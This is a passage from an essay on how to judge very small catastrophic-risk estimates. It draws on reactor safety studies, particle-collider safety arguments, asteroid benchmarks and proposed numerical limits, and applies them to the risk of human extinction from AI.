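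WASH-1400 put the uncertainty in its reactor probabilities at a factor of 5 either way, which puts the yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 early deaths between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 200,000. Lewis and colleagues would not say what the factor should have been. If it was 100, the range is from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, and reactors could be anywhere from a hundredth to 100 times as dangerous as meteorites.

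Operating experience did little to narrow this down. Commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 67 per reactor-year at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculated rate was 300 times lower, so nearly all the reassurance came from the fault trees. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate far below what experience had established.

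In January 1979 the regulator withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and said it no longer regarded the report's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method in the policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). In attached instructions, it told staff never to use WASH-1400 to compare reactors with other risks without showing the wide uncertainty. The same rule is sensible for any comparison with a natural hazard, including comparisons of AI with asteroids.

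Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It had lost cooling water through a valve that stuck open, and WASH-1400 had identified small leaks of coolant as more important than engineers had thought. Wellock describes how this restored much of the study's reputation. The accident supported using fault trees to find weaknesses, but it didn't support the study's overall meltdown rate. If that rate was right, even 100 reactors would have had only about a 2% chance of a meltdown in the three and a half years after publication.

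A single accident can't show how far off the rate was, and specialists kept disagreeing. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study was probably too pessimistic, and that if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said decades later that the frequencies had turned out "more or less right". If so, Rasmussen's team produced decent estimates but greatly overstated how well they knew them.

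### Colliders and the asteroid test

In 1999 some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. In the scenario that physicists examined most closely, the collisions would create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Theory gave good reasons to think this impossible. Physicists also argued from observation that the collisions were safe, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and the stars have survived.

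One group used observations of stars to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected that this was still far too high. He multiplied this bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that most theories of risk treat a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths. The same calculation gives 60,000 expected deaths for a second group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000.

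These numbers are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. He criticized people for treating the limits as enough reassurance on their own. The first group wrote that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. But over that time, a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent then asked what limit would match the rules for other hazards. British guidance on nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed people, often only a handful, below 1 in a million a year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths when everyone in the world is at risk gave a limit of about 1 in a million billion (10^−15) a year. Counting the people who would otherwise live in the future lowered the limit to 10^−22.

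Some of those involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". An artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts the chance of an impact by a 10 km asteroid at about 1 in 100 million a year. Because people might survive one, he divides this by ten to get a threshold of about 1 in a billion a year. The first group's bound for the collider is 1 in 500 million a year, so it passes only if the benchmark is the chance of an impact rather than of extinction.

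Kent knew thoughtful people who found the test reasonable, but he sided with those who thought it irrational. Natural deaths don't normally excuse avoidable ones. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by saying that far more people die naturally. People also don't have to accept the asteroid risk, since they can look for asteroids and perhaps deflect them.

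As astronomers find more asteroids and show that they will miss Earth, the remaining risk this century falls, so the asteroid test becomes stricter. A collider that was acceptable one year could become unacceptable the next because of a new telescope. It's hard to see why whether an experiment is safe enough should depend on that.

Even this lenient test would be very hard for AI to pass. A limit of 1 in a billion a year adds up to about 1 in 13 million by 2100. The superforecasters in the XPT put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which is 49,000 times the limit, and the estimate from the tournament's AI experts was 385,000 times the limit. The public's estimate depended on how FRI asked the question. One median was 2%, which is 256,000 times the limit, but the median was 1 in 30 million when people were shown examples of low probabilities, which is low enough to pass.

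### When the safety argument might be wrong

The collider bounds have another weakness, which applies to every very low estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

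A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds 1 in a million to the risk, bringing the total to just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The table applies the same two guesses to other reported figures.

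| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 10% | 9.99% |

The first row is meant seriously. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. When an estimate is that small, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that somebody has made a mistake.

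A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The main safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument.

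That collider ran for five years on a flawed safety argument. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument didn't account for the anthropic shadow, the fact that nobody would be around to observe a universe in which planets like ours had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, the upper bound on the risk fell to less than 1 in a trillion a year. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real.

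Doubt about an argument could just as well lower as raise a risk estimate near the middle of the scale, but a risk of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall, so doubt is much more likely to raise it. Ord and colleagues respond to the worry that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

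The remedy for a safety argument that might be wrong is a second argument that doesn't share its mistakes. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes without harm. If both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars still put a limit on how fast a black hole could grow. All three arguments would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous, but they aren't fully independent because they all rely on current physics. Reactor engineers face the same problem when a common cause can make several safety systems fail together.

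Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, which makes a natural extinction risk above about 1 in 870 per century hard to believe, even if astronomers' reasoning about asteroids is badly wrong. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a flaw therefore adds at most about 1 in a million to Ord's estimate of 1 in a million. No comparable evidence limits how high the risk from AI could be if a reassuring argument about it turned out to be wrong.

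Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk of extinction from AI this century is 1 in a million, the same as from asteroids. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 2%, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. The sceptic would have to be 99.995% sure of the argument to keep the overall risk near 2 in a million. Doubt also changes a pessimist's estimate, but by a smaller factor. If a pessimist's argument for a 10% risk has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 0.1%, the overall risk is about 5%.

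A sceptic can fairly point out that the 2% is arbitrary, and Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. The formula can't establish that AI is dangerous, but it shows how much confidence someone needs before treating AI as no worse than an asteroid.

### Setting a limit for AI

A 2022 law required the US government to assess global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), produced by the research organisation RAND to meet that requirement, compared AI with asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change. Much of the comparison is about how each risk is changing. RAND expected the risks that people influence, including AI, to grow over the next decade, unlike those from impacts and supervolcanoes. Comparing how risks are changing doesn't require a common unit, so it avoids many of the problems of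 comparing probabilities. But it doesn't show which risk is larger, because a rising risk can still be small.

The oldest proposed limit is the one that Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly set for the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. According to a 1959 interview, he ruled out a test if the chance was above three in a million, and went ahead because the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a number, and Hans Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Tegmark and his colleagues have since proposed that AI companies calculate the chance of losing control of their systems, which they call the Compton constant.

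In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses aviation instead. He counts about one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights and offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten our species. He doesn't say what the AI equivalent of a flight is. If it is the release of one new system, a company that releases ten a year could run a risk of 1 in a million a year and stay within the limit.

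| Proposed limit | What it applies to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as reported | One bomb test | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Price, from aviation | One "flight" | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Asteroid test | One year | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Kent, from radiation rules | One year | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

The strictest of these limits is billions of times lower than the loosest, but for many people the choice between them makes no difference. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is more than 1,000 times even Compton's limit. The choice does matter to the lowest forecasters in the XPT, where one in twenty put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below about 1 in a million. A risk of 1 in a million would meet Compton's limit, but not Price's if the whole period counts as one flight.

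None of these limits takes account of benefits. Kent accepts that this criticism is partly fair, since a discovery might save many lives. Compton was weighing his risk against losing a world war. Someone who thinks AI will prevent pandemics or cure most diseases could reasonably tolerate more risk than someone who expects better chatbots. But Kent says that even a benefit large enough to justify a risk doesn't make the risk negligible.

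Checking whether a company has met such a limit is harder than choosing one. Around 1970 the AEC's staff adopted an informal goal of 1 in a million for a major accident, and Wellock notes that confirming probabilities that low would have taken generations of operating experience. Meanwhile, manufacturers could calculate almost any probability. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff thought the shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 attempts. A numerical limit for AI would likewise tempt companies to calculate a risk low enough to meet it.

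Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend that AI companies borrow methods from other industries, such as grids that rank each risk by likelihood and severity, but warn that these won't be enough for catastrophic risks. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), they and Markus Anderljung suggest that companies set a numerical limit on tolerable risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, and then base most decisions on tests of those capabilities. This seems the best way to use such a limit when nobody can measure the risk itself, although companies would still have to guess how much risk each capability creates.

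The AI rules in force in 2026 mostly do not specify how much risk is acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but sets no maximum probability for such harm. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, based mainly on what their models can do.

### Which comparisons people accept

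A benchmark may be accurate and still annoy the people it is supposed to reassure. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers on explaining risks to their neighbours. They sorted risk comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected people to find them. Comparisons in the top rank are with the same risk at another time, with a standard, or with someone else's estimate of the risk. Those in the second rank are between doing something and not doing it, or between different ways of solving the same problem. Comparisons with unrelated hazards, such as smoking or lightning, are in the bottom rank because they seem to imply that people have no right to object.

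By this ranking, comparing AI with asteroids is about the worst choice. Comparing the risk from this year's AI systems with the risk from last year's, or the risk with and without a proposed safety measure, would be among the better ones.

The ranking came from experience and judgement. Emilie Roth and her colleagues tested it in 1990 by asking four groups of people to rate 14 of the manual's own example statements, and the ratings had no correlation with the manual's predictions. Those people were judging statements by an imaginary plant manager, though, and might have been less forgiving about a plant in their own town. Their results are a good reason not to treat the five ranks as established fact. They don't show that people would accept the asteroid test, because accepting that test would mean agreeing to a risk, not just rating a sentence.

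### Attention and coercion

Price is more concerned with deciding which risks deserve attention than with setting a limit. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should look into it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. Its editors would have needed to be extremely sure to dismiss a risk to 8 billion people responsibly, and Price thinks they can't have had the expertise for that.

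His example of getting it wrong is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could disable its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle programme lost two craft in 135 flights.

The usual objection is that this lets anyone with a frightening enough story demand attention. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. Price accepts the point in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. The reply works only if those probabilities are meaningful, which critics deny.

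In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on governments that want to restrict AI. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing open models, for example, would owe those companies an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% wouldn't count as one. They also worry that multiplying any probability by billions of lives will seem to justify almost any measure.

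These positions conflict less than they appear to. Price asks people to investigate a risk and take it seriously, which has little downside if the risk turns out to be small. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions, which have large downsides. Someone could agree with both, and fund research on AI catastrophe while opposing a ban based on present estimates.

The disagreement is over who has to justify their actions. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a company's freedom to build AI and ask the government to justify interfering. Kent starts from the public, who never agreed to the collider, and asks the physicists to justify exposing people to its risk. If AI carries even a modest chance of killing people who had no say in building it, leaving companies alone also imposes a risk without consent. Doubtful probabilities make both justifications harder, so we can't use them alone to decide which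 side has to give one.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that this claim is oddly confident for people who think nobody can estimate the risk, and that policies should also have to work if the risk is high. The second point is fair, because a policy that does some good when the risk is negligible could be cheap and popular but much too weak if Hubinger is right.
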